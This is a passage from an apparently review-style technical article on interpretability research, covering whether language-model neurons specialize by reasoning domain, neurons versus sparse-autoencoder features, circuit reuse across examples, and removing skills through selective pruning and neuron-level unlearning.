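Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials. The clusters could therefore reflect what the prompts are about rather than the reasoning they require.

Pairing the inputs removes part of this problem. A neuron that responds to any mention of a person has the same activation on "Ali just won" and "Ali just lost", so attribution patching gives it a score of zero. But a neuron that responds to pleasant words could still rank high on several emotion tasks.

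Han and colleagues addressed the objection in two ways. They first ran the same analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and represents the meanings of words but can't solve most of the reasoning tasks. It answered both versions of a problem correctly in 77% of language pairs but in only 3% to 9% of pairs in the other three domains. Guessing would get 25% of pairs right, but GPT-2 scored lower because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped 2.67 times as much as tasks in different domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant. GPT-2 therefore separates language from reasoning but hardly separates the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

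They describe the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in the large models, which overstates the difference. The standardized difference between within-domain and cross-domain overlap was 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the large models, so the gap could be as small as a factor of two. GPT-2 is also a poor control for vocabulary. It has only 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so its top 0.1% is about 37 neurons, and it represents word meanings less well than a model hundreds of times its size. Its weak clusters are consistent with clustering that comes with the ability to reason, but also with clustering that comes from a richer knowledge of words.

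In the second test, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways and grouped the tasks by each measure. They also estimated how strongly being in the same domain predicts neuron overlap after accounting for prompt similarity.

| Measure of similarity | Match with the four domains (adjusted Rand index) | Remaining effect of sharing a domain |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | – |
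| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Qwen's own input embeddings | 0.04 | 0.42 |

The low score for word frequencies makes shared vocabulary an unlikely explanation for the clustering. The formal reasoning tasks, for example, include sums in digits, sums written out in words, logic puzzles about farmers and chefs, and Python code, which have little vocabulary in common. Similarity of meaning is harder to rule out. The effect of sharing a domain remains statistically significant after controlling for sentence embeddings, but it is only about a third as large as with the other three measures. A good part of the clustering therefore correlates with sentence meaning, and embeddings from the large models' own middle layers might account for more of it.

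All four measures also compare only the prompts, not the answers. Most of the arithmetic tasks have a number as the answer, and the emotion tasks have an emotion word. Some neurons in late layers may help the model choose among numbers regardless of the calculation, in which case tasks with numerical answers would share them. Li, Pang and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments raised a similar concern, since many of the neurons they found may have helped the model choose an answer letter. Posing the same problems with different types of answers would show how much the type of answer contributes to the domains.

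### Why specialization might arise without an energy cost

One of several explanations neuroscientists give for the brain's separate networks is that they save energy. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and giving each kind of task its own neurons is one way to keep most of them silent. Ordinary transformers save nothing by keeping neurons inactive, and their training objective doesn't penalize activity. Han and colleagues conclude that specialization doesn't require pressure to save energy.

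A suggested alternative explanation is that separate neurons reduce interference. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require grammar, deduction, guesses about motives and some physics, all at once. If the same neurons carried all this information, the signals could become hard to tell apart. Learning could also suffer, because an update that improves arithmetic would disturb whatever else depends on the same neurons. Separate groups of neurons would reduce both problems in brains and transformers alike.

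The first conclusion holds for energy itself, but it doesn't rule out a pressure toward low activity. Transformers tend to become sparse during training, which could encourage separate groups of neurons much as an energy budget would. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because the networks that Li, You and colleagues trained on random data also became sparse, even though they had no skills to separate.

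Han and colleagues did not test the interference explanation, and one result from the previous section fits it poorly. The experts in the ordinary mixture-of-experts model of Wang, Bhagia and Min could have divided the work by subject, but they mostly specialized in types of words. If interference between subjects were strong, one might expect it to have led them to specialize by subject. This is only a mild objection, because the penalty for uneven use of experts may have prevented specialization by subject, and because a subject such as law is not the same as a kind of reasoning.

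A language model could pick up some of its brain-like division from its human-written training text, which may reflect how people divide up their thinking. That would weaken Han and colleagues' analogy to wings, which evolved separately in bats and birds. The match between the tasks and the brain networks is also partly assumed because, as Han and colleagues note, many of these tasks have not been tested in brain scanners.

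## Whether the single neuron is the right unit

Han and colleagues separated four task domains by their neurons, but Hanna and colleagues, who treated each feed-forward layer as a single part of a circuit, found much weaker separation. The choice of unit can therefore determine whether specialization is visible. Besides neurons, experts and whole layers, researchers use learned features as units, which a second network extracts from the model's activations.

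### The case against neurons

The main objection to using single neurons as the unit is superposition, in which several features share a neuron. Ablating such a neuron damages each of those features a little and removes none. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" and gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in the same study's small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

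Other evidence from 2023 came from sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a property of a text from a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, it may be dedicated to that property. If the classifier needs many neurons, and each also responds to other things, the model has probably spread the property over shared neurons. Language models contain clear examples of both. But a probe measures only what can be detected from activations, and needing ten neurons is weak evidence of superposition by itself, because the classifier would also need ten if each neuron covered a different part of the property.

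Many researchers responded by replacing neurons with learned features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a vector $x$ inside the model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j + \varepsilon$$

The $d_j$ are the directions, $b$ is a constant, and $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, which is zero for nearly all features on any given token. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is what the dictionary fails to reproduce. Using features requires training an SAE for every layer, and the error term has no interpretation. But if superposition is widespread, features should be much better than neurons at isolating a task.

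### A circuit of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons and SAE features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four templates, they used 300 sentence pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", to find the circuit of units that matter, then tested it on 40 new pairs. They measured how much the model preferred the right verb form. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of this preference that remains when all other units are set to their means, and its completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

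The first change was to define neurons as a feed-forward layer's hidden units. Earlier comparisons had mostly tested SAE features against the entries of the layer's output vector, which have no special status. The change made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

The other change was to compute the score with relevance patching (RelP) instead of integrated gradients, which take several backward passes and can be noisy in deep models. RelP needs only one backward pass, through a copy of the model in which each nonlinear step becomes a multiplication by a fixed number. This helps with functions such as SiLU. At an input of −1.28, SiLU's output is −0.28 but its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient assigns the input no contribution. RelP fixes SiLU's multiplier at its current value of 0.22, and −1.28 × 0.22 gives the correct contribution of −0.28.

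With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons, or 0.04% of the model's feed-forward neurons, were nearly perfectly faithful and complete. They were as small as circuits made of SAE features from the feed-forward outputs. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, since Arora and colleagues count one neuron at two token positions as two units.

This is strong evidence that agreement doesn't require learned features, at least in short sentences built from templates. It doesn't show that 200 neurons perform the task alone, because only feed-forward neurons were candidates for ablation and attention apparently kept working throughout. The experiment also didn't test what else those neurons do. In a second case, Arora and colleagues studied questions that require two steps, from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step and changed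 the model's answer by steering them.

### How clean neurons are

Cammarata goes further and argues that most neurons are understandable one at a time. Cammarata bases this on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". By this estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

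On this view, much of what looks like polysemanticity comes from how neurons develop. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron mixed two unrelated things. Network size also affects how broadly a neuron responds. In image models that Cammarata trained across a 300-fold range of sizes, a small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had neurons for particular kinds of car.

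The 90% figure depends on judgments about how many weak activations to include and what counts as one thing, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The two figures come from different models and criteria, so comparing them can't show how much of the change is due to the networks and how much to the tools.

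The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues reports more direct tests, all in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A second model used written descriptions of neurons to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which made the test easier. In a harder test, the second model simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token, and the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues still found some polysemantic neurons.

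The sparsity result looks less simple in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 models needed per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss in each. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even 14,000 is far more than the 200 neurons in the agreement circuit. The difference in tasks helps explain this, since the circuit only has to choose between "is" and "are", while a low loss requires the model to get everything else about the next token right too.

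inneratom-ai also found that neurons inside experts look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The choice of texts could matter as well. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

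Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Earlier research had suggested that a vector's meaning changes from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Shone and Dunlap also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be distributed across many neurons and still be interpretable.

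None of this settles whether neurons are specific to tasks, because many tasks can depend on a neuron with a single clear function. For example, the output of the neuron that adds "John" to the residual stream has one meaning, but ablating it could harm answers to questions about both password-cracking software and the Gospels. Similarly, a neuron that responds only to plural nouns could matter for translation, summarization and grammar tests. The debate about polysemanticity is mostly about whether people can describe a neuron, but someone who wants to remove a skill needs to know which tasks use the neuron.

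### Six tasks at two levels of detail

Li and Subramani tested task specificity directly, using both coarse and fine units, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The coarse units are attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of them. The fine units are individual feed-forward neurons.

The six tasks are two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", a name task, a color task, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. In the name task, a sentence mentions two people, one of whom gives something away, and the model has to name the other. In the color task, the model reads a description of colored objects and picks the letter of the right answer. Each task has 1,000 examples, and each example has a near-copy with a different answer.

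For every example, Li and Subramani score all units and keep the top 10%. They use RelP and also EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between the example and its near-copy. If $C_i$ is the set for example $i$, the task's circuit $S_P$ contains every unit that appears in at least a share $P$ of these sets. Consistency is then

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

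which is the average share of an example's set that belongs to the task's circuit. Suppose four examples have the sets {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6}, {1, 2, 7, 8} and {1, 9, 10, 11}. With $P$ at 50%, the task's circuit is {1, 2}. It covers half of the first three sets and a quarter of the last, so the reuse is 44%. With $P$ at 100%, only unit 1 is left and the reuse is 25%.

They then zero the task's circuit and measure its necessity and specificity, as defined in the first section, on 200 new examples. The random set used to measure necessity has the same number and types of units as the circuit but shares no units with it. If addition loses 70 points when its own circuit is zeroed and an average of 20 points when each of the other five is zeroed in turn, its specificity gap is 50 points. The table gives the results with $P$ at 50%.

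| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Neurons are specific to a task but seldom recur from example to example, unlike components, which recur but aren't task-specific. Replacing activations with their means instead of with zero led to the same conclusions.

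### Why components look alike for every task

The result for components is partly due to how few there are. Gemma 2 2B has 26 feed-forward layers and 208 attention heads, so the top 10% for an example is 23 components. In the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the units in the EAP-IG circuits are feed-forward layers. If all 23 are feed-forward layers, any two examples must share at least 20 of them, whatever their tasks, which makes high reuse and low specificity almost unavoidable. RelP circuits contain a different mix of components, and their specificity gap is slightly larger but still far smaller than that of neurons.

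Li and Subramani also tested whether the components that two tasks don't share are specific to one task, this time using only components that appeared in every example of a task. Zeroing the components exclusive to one task generally hurt the other tasks at least as much as it hurt that task. Addition was the exception. It lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were zeroed, while the other tasks lost 25% on average. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were part of all six circuits, and 14 of them were feed-forward layers.

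These results are a reason to be cautious about studies that interpret overlap as a shared method. Li and Subramani mention an earlier finding that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads. Those heads might carry out the same algorithm in both tasks, or the model might need them for any text. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a comparison with unrelated tasks.

### What the neuron circuits isolate

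The specificity of the neuron circuits is probably real. Circuit size can't produce the average gap between the damage from removing a task's own circuit and the damage from removing another task's. Removing a larger circuit would tend to do more damage on every task, but each circuit counts equally on both sides of the comparison. The overlap between two tasks' circuits was also near zero for almost every pair except the two halves of ARC. Counting those halves as different tasks makes the average gap an underestimate.

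The color task and ARC both require a letter as the answer, yet their circuits hardly overlap. This suggests that the circuits don't consist mainly of neurons for answering with letters, which was a concern with the "good" and "bad" neurons of Li, Pang and colleagues. Neurons that favor one particular letter could still be important, but they might miss the 50% threshold because they would matter in only some examples.

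Two tasks don't fit the pattern. Zeroing the neuron circuit for the name task left accuracy unchanged. Attention heads may perform most of the computation instead, as they do in the best-known circuit for this task, found in GPT-2 Small. Necessity was also low for logical expressions, but this is hard to interpret because four of the five models scored only 57% to 72% on that task. Always giving the same answer would score about 50% if "true" and "false" are equally common.

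The scoring method strongly affects which units a circuit contains. Neuron circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.16, which means that two lists of equal length would share about 28% of their neurons. That is far more than expected by chance, but switching methods would still replace most of the list. For components the index was 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks. Some disagreement is legitimate, because RelP estimates the effect of restoring an activation in the near-copy, while EAP-IG averages over inputs between the two versions. Still, a claim that a particular neuron belongs to a task's circuit needs support from more than one method.

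Learned features did not resolve the conflict between consistency and specificity. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tested them, SAE features had a specificity gap of 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons, and recurred only slightly more often. If superposition were the main reason that neurons seldom recur, features should have recurred much more often, unless the SAEs were too imperfect to show the difference.

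A unit between the single neuron and the whole layer may be more useful. Experts are one option, and *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) offers another. It splits a layer's activations into a small number of patterns, each a weighted group of neurons that tend to be active together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, steering with these groups worked better than steering with SAE features. Related concepts also shared some combinations of neurons. It is an open question whether such groups recur across a task's examples more than single neurons do, and Reuse would be a suitable measure.

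### Reuse during pretraining

Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model with published checkpoints, through pretraining. Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of the run. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found that functional experts appear early and then remain stable. These findings can both be true because the two measures differ. An expert can keep its role while the model learns to treat individual examples of a task differently, which would lower reuse.

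The decline may also have little to do with skills. OLMo-2-1B was near chance on these tasks for most of pretraining, so the early circuits came from a model that couldn't solve them. A model that relies on a few frequent words and gives every question the same answer could have very high reuse. For the same reason, Li and Subramani consider their necessity results for this model hard to interpret.

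### A stable ranking with changing neurons

A reuse of 3.9% is compatible with the stable rankings in earlier sections because a ranking averages over many examples, while reuse is measured one example at a time. Wang, Wen and colleagues found similar rankings of skill neurons with different random label words, and the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues identified worked on new sentences.

Low reuse doesn't imply that a fixed list of neurons must fail. If ten neurons each handled sums ending in a different digit, each would matter in about a tenth of all addition problems. None would appear in half of the examples, so the reuse would be zero. Yet all ten would have high average scores and rank at the top in any large sample of problems, and ablating them would eliminate the skill completely.

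Science questions could work differently, with each question depending on neurons for its own facts. If so, a list of neurons based on 1,000 questions will contain the ones those questions share and miss many that the next question depends on. A larger sample helps only if the same facts come up again.

A simple statistical model shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose a neuron's score on an example is its average score plus a random deviation, that both follow a normal distribution, and that differences between the averages make up 27% of the total variance. Three quantities follow:

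- The average ranking is almost perfectly reproducible. Scores averaged over 1,000 examples would correlate at 0.997 with scores averaged over another 1,000.
- The top 10% of neurons for two single examples would share only about a fifth of their members. Chance alone would give a tenth.
- Reuse at the 50% threshold would be about 3.9%, the same as the measured median for EAP-IG.

This shows that a reuse of 3.9% is no evidence against a stable ranking, but it doesn't prove that the rankings in these models are that stable, because real scores are unlikely to follow a normal distribution. In the same model, a fixed list of the 10% of neurons with the highest average scores would include only about a third of the top neurons for a typical example.

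The lists that Li and Subramani ablated were much shorter. A reuse of 3.9% means that roughly 900 to 1,400 of the 23,000 to 35,000 neurons in each example's set recur. Since every neuron on the list appears in at least half of the sets, the list can have at most twice that many neurons, or 0.8% of the model's total. Yet zeroing the neurons on such a list removed about half of the model's accuracy beyond what random ablation removed. The recurring neurons seem much more important than the rest, and many neurons in an example's top 10% probably make little difference.

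It is therefore hard to choose a threshold for removing a skill with a fixed list of neurons. Requiring neurons to appear in 85% of examples reduced necessity to between 0.05 and 0.19, because very few neurons qualified. A longer list would include more of the neurons that only some examples use, but also more neurons that serve other tasks. Han and colleagues saw this loss of specificity when they went from the top 0.1% of neurons to the top 5%.

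The breadth of the task matters too. Arora and colleagues use agreement sentences that repeat four templates and always require the same decision, which is close to the best case for a fixed list. In Li and Subramani's experiments, reuse was higher for the color task and logical expressions, both highly uniform, than for the other tasks. A list that works on uniform examples may work much less well on varied questions that require the same skill.

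Average accuracy after ablation can hide this problem. If it falls from 90% to 45%, the model might have become unreliable on every question, or it might have lost half of the question types and kept the others. A better test would leave out some types when choosing the neurons. For addition, a researcher could choose neurons using only sums that don't end in 7, then check whether the ablated model can still compute sums that do.

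## Whether removing task neurons removes the skill and spares the rest

A model that can no longer add after an ablation may have lost arithmetic, or it may have lost the ability to write sentences. A clean removal of a skill has to meet three conditions:

- Performance on the target skill falls to the level of guessing.
- Performance on unrelated tasks and on predicting ordinary text stays about the same.
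- Ablating an equally large random set of neurons harms neither the target skill nor anything else.

Guessing scores 50% on some tasks and 0% on others, so it helps to express the loss as a share of the model's advantage over guessing:

$$\text{removal} = \frac{\text{intact accuracy} - \text{ablated accuracy}}{\text{intact accuracy} - \text{guessing}}$$

A removal of 100% means the skill is gone. At a much higher value, the model scores far below guessing, usually because it has stopped giving valid answers. For ordinary text, the usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely tokens.

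A table of tasks ablated against tasks tested shows all of this together. The numbers below are invented.

| Neurons ablated | Addition | Sentiment | Science questions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 92% | 70% | 10.0 |
| Addition | 2% | 91% | 68% | 10.2 |
| Sentiment | 88% | 71% | 69% | 10.1 |
| Science questions | 31% | 60% | 26% | 45.0 |
| Random | 89% | 92% | 69% | 10.1 |
| (Guessing) | 0% | 50% | 25% | – |

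Addition is the only skill that ablation almost entirely removes (98%) while sparing the rest. Ablating the sentiment neurons harms nothing else but removes only half of the skill. Ablating the science neurons removes 98% of the advantage on science questions but also ruins performance on everything else.

A single average can hide these differences. Li and Subramani's specificity gap for addition would be 57.5 points here. It would be 87 points if ablating the science neurons left addition at 90%, even though the addition neurons would be unchanged. A study should therefore report the whole table, as Han and colleagues could do for their 46 tasks.

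### Selective pruning

*Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) introduces selective pruning, a method for removing a skill from a model. It requires a "forget" dataset that represents the skill to remove and a "retain" dataset that represents what the model should keep.

1. Run the model on the forget dataset and record each neuron's average absolute activation. This is the neuron's importance for the skill.
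2. Do the same on the retain dataset.
3. Divide the first number by the second, with a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{importance on forget data}}{\text{importance on retain data} + \epsilon}$$

4. Delete the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores by setting their weights and biases to zero.
5. Compute the scores again on the pruned model and repeat. After 50 rounds, no feed-forward neurons are left, so the experimenter has to choose where to stop.

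Recomputing the scores matters because other parts of a model sometimes take over when one part is removed. Each measurement uses a sample of about 100,000 next-token predictions.

Suppose the goal is to forget code, and three neurons have these average activations:

| Neuron | On code | On other text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| B | 3.00 | 2.50 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 |

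The method deletes C first, although C is almost inactive and probably does little for code, and then deletes A. It spares B, the most active of the three on code, because B is nearly as active on other text. Ranking by the ratio therefore favors neurons whose activity on code is high relative to other text over those that contribute most to code.

Pochinkov and Schoots tested three families of models that predict the next token (OPT, Galactica and Pythia), with about 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters, as well as RoBERTa and image transformers. They tried to separate code from the Pile (a large collection of general text from which they had filtered most code), Python from code in general, and pictures of birds from other pictures.

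In the largest OPT model, pruning that reduced next-token accuracy on code by 35% reduced accuracy on the Pile by 5%, and pruning that reduced code accuracy by 80% reduced Pile accuracy by 20%. By the time perplexity on code had risen 64-fold, perplexity on the Pile had doubled. The pruning is clearly selective, but it also does substantial damage to the model's performance on general text.

Next-token accuracy is also an indirect measure of programming skill. Much of a program is brackets, indentation and repeated names, which a model can predict without being able to write a working program. Selectivity was slightly better when Pochinkov and Schoots ignored the 50 most common tokens, so the result doesn't depend on them. They leave open whether pruning removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted like code.

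### Why some skills separate better than others

Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text, perhaps because programming languages share most of the knowledge a model needs. Bird images were easy to separate from other images. Skills were generally harder to separate in smaller models than in larger ones.

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, may also affect how easily skills can be separated. OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa were trained with it, and Pythia was not. Pochinkov and Schoots found that skills were easier to separate in the models trained with dropout, although they had expected dropout to make this harder by spreading each skill over more backup neurons. The table gives the largest difference they reached between the loss on code and the loss on the Pile.

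| Model | Trained with dropout | Pruning feed-forward neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa 355M | Yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| OPT 1.3B | Yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica 1.3B | Yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia 1.4B | No | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Dropout in the feed-forward layers may make the neurons there more specific to a task, but the evidence is thin. The models compared also differ in their training data, and OPT is the only one with ReLU. Comparing two copies of one model that differ only in dropout would test this directly.

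Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, applied almost the same method to Mistral 7B, using 19 kinds of text. For each kind, they pruned neurons until next-token accuracy on it fell by about 20%, which took 3.4% of the neurons on average. The table shows some of their results as percentages of the original accuracy. Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer sites, many of them about programming. PubMed Central contains medical papers, PhilPapers philosophy papers, and EuroParl the proceedings of the European Parliament.

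| Pruned for | Code | Stack Exchange | Biology | PubMed Central | PhilPapers | EuroParl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 78 | 86 | 99 | 94 | 97 | 99 |
| Stack Exchange | 76 | 77 | 98 | 93 | 95 | 97 |
| Biology | 100 | 99 | 78 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| PubMed Central | 96 | 95 | 92 | 79 | 94 | 96 |
| PhilPapers | 97 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 78 | 44 |

Biology separates well from the other texts in the table. Pruning for Stack Exchange harms code as much as it harms Stack Exchange, while pruning for code harms Stack Exchange less. This asymmetry makes sense if the neurons that distinguish Stack Exchange from general text are mostly code neurons and Stack Exchange contains a lot of ordinary prose that doesn't depend on them.

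The strangest result is that pruning for PhilPapers did more than twice as much damage to EuroParl as pruning for EuroParl itself, which left 78%. Language may explain this, since the EuroParl proceedings are in many languages and some of the philosophy papers are not in English. If so, pruning for PhilPapers removed some of the model's ability to handle other languages, which the dataset's name doesn't suggest.

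The damage also carried over to exam questions in MMLU. After pruning for PubMed Central, accuracy on professional medicine was 65% of its original level. Pruning for FreeLaw, a collection of legal texts, left accuracy on professional law at 100% of its original level, but so did many unrelated prunings, so the law questions may not be able to show a loss. The most surprising gain, to 118% of the original accuracy on abstract algebra after pruning for code, is probably noise. That subject has only 100 questions, and the reported percentages fit a starting score of 28 correct answers, which is close to guessing. The gain would then be only five questions.

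Skills may sometimes be hard to separate simply because their texts look alike. Pochinkov and colleagues also selected neurons in a randomly initialized copy of Mistral, which has no skills. The neurons selected for different kinds of text overlapped in a pattern that partly resembled the one in the trained model. Similar texts contain similar tokens, which activate the same neurons even in an untrained network.

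All of these removals are partial. In the image model, pruning became much less selective when the target was an 80% loss instead of 50%. Pochinkov and colleagues think this happened because the attention layers, which they did not prune, still carried a strong signal about the class.

### When a few neurons support everything

Selective pruning works less well in some newer models. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) tested it on Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B, using GSM8K for mathematics, MBPP for Python and MMLU for general knowledge. Pruning removed mathematics and kept Python, but it failed completely at removing Python while keeping mathematics. The models produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of their neurons, which is about 46 of the 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3 8B.

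Li, Sun and Weng suspect that mathematics and code share neurons, but a more likely cause is a small number of neurons that the model needs for any text. Overlap between the two skills alone wouldn't explain why removing so few neurons does so much damage, or why the output is nonsense instead of bad mathematics. Pochinkov and Schoots had the same problem when they pruned Llama 2 7B to make it less toxic. The first round removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons. It reduced the share of toxic outputs from 1.5% to zero, and MMLU accuracy fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second round, MMLU accuracy was 0% and perplexity was above 100,000. They suspect that the second round deleted neurons with very large activations, which affect how the model rescales its vectors. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) also describes critical neurons whose disruption causes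 failures across several language abilities.

The ratio score doesn't protect such neurons. Suppose one has an average activation of 40 on code and 8 on mathematics because the tokens that trigger it are more common in code. Its score for forgetting code is 5, so the method may delete it early even though mathematics also depends on it. Its score for forgetting mathematics is 0.2, so the method keeps it. This could explain why pruning works in only one direction. A broader retain dataset should reduce the risk, though the Llama 2 result shows that general knowledge can seem intact until one more round of pruning destroys it.

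Li, Sun and Weng propose two gentler methods. One of them, Neuron Adjust, changes a neuron's input only when the value is more typical of the skill to forget than of the skill to keep. Suppose the aim is to forget code and keep mathematics, and a neuron's input averages 2 on code, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1. If the input is 2.5, one standard deviation above the code average, the method has a 96.5% probability of replacing it with −1, one standard deviation below the mathematics average. Neuron Adjust preserved general knowledge much better than pruning. In a test with seven languages, it removed English, Spanish and Hindi with fairly little effect on the others, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also reduced performance in at least one other language.

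The other method, Key Space Detection, usually cut performance on the target skill by more than 80% and performance elsewhere by less than 10%. It checks whether a layer's activations fall within the range typical of the unwanted skill, and if they do, it stops the model and prints a message that the query is not valid. This filters out queries but leaves the skill in the model, so the results don't show that the skill can be removed. Both sets of results also somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because Li, Sun and Weng ran each experiment three times and reported the best run.

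Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, studied versions of Qwen2.5 that specialize in mathematics or code. They ranked neurons by their average activation on text from the specialty minus their average activation on other text, divided by the standard deviation. Deleting the 10% most specific neurons destroyed performance and left the output incoherent. Deleting the 10% least specific lowered the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's accuracy on GSM8K only from 94.5% to 92.2%. The choice of neurons clearly matters for mathematics, but the incoherent output means that deleting the most specific ones damaged other abilities too.

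Their results also show that a study of side effects can miss serious damage if it scores only the answers. When they deleted the 30% of neurons least specific to mathematics, the same model still solved 68.7% of the problems, but 99.7% of its outputs ended in a repetitive loop or failed to stop. Many of those outputs contained the correct answer before the loop began.

### Neurons that seven tasks share

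If a few shared neurons cause most of the side effects, leaving them out of the ablated set should make ablation more specific. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, tried this with seven models and seven tasks. Three tasks are multiple-choice questions about law from LexEval, LexGLUE and LEXam. The others are math word problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) and translation (WMT19).

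They ranked neurons by the signed product of gradient and activation, then zeroed the top 0.5% for each task. Their neurons include entries of the vectors used to compute attention weights, and in Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS the top-ranked neurons are concentrated among these entries. The results are therefore only partly about feed-forward neurons.

The table gives the scores of Gemma 3 12B.

| Task | Intact | Task's neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
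|---|---|---|---|
| LexEval | 28.5% | 0.4% | 51.6% |
| LexGLUE | 47.3% | 7.2% | 62.6% |
| LEXam | 39.8% | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| GSM8K | 85.9% | 0.1% | 77.2% |
| MedQA | 61.3% | 0.2% | 58.1% |
| PIQA | 82.4% | 1.4% | 82.2% |
| WMT19 | 80.7% | 0.0% | 75.0% |

These falls are too large to be explained by loss of skill alone. PIQA questions have two options, so a model with no physical common sense would still score about 50%. Gemma scored 1.4%, which the formula above counts as 250% removal. The model probably stopped giving valid answers to that kind of prompt. The random control is also less reassuring than Onami and colleagues suggest by calling it almost identical to the baseline. Under random ablation, Gemma lost most of its score on LEXam and nearly doubled its score on LexEval, so the legal scores seem very sensitive to small disturbances.

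The effect on the other six tasks differed between models. The next table shows this effect and the number of neurons in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks.

| Model | Neurons ablated per task | Shared by all seven tasks | Effect on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 9,338 | 1,310 (14%) | Mostly small |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4,945 | 359 (7%) | Mostly small |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1,305 | 0 | Mostly small |
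| Olmo 3 7B | 5,488 | 1,078 (20%) | Near-total loss, except from GSM8K and LexGLUE neurons |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,570 | 2,055 (37%) | Near-total loss, except from GSM8K neurons |
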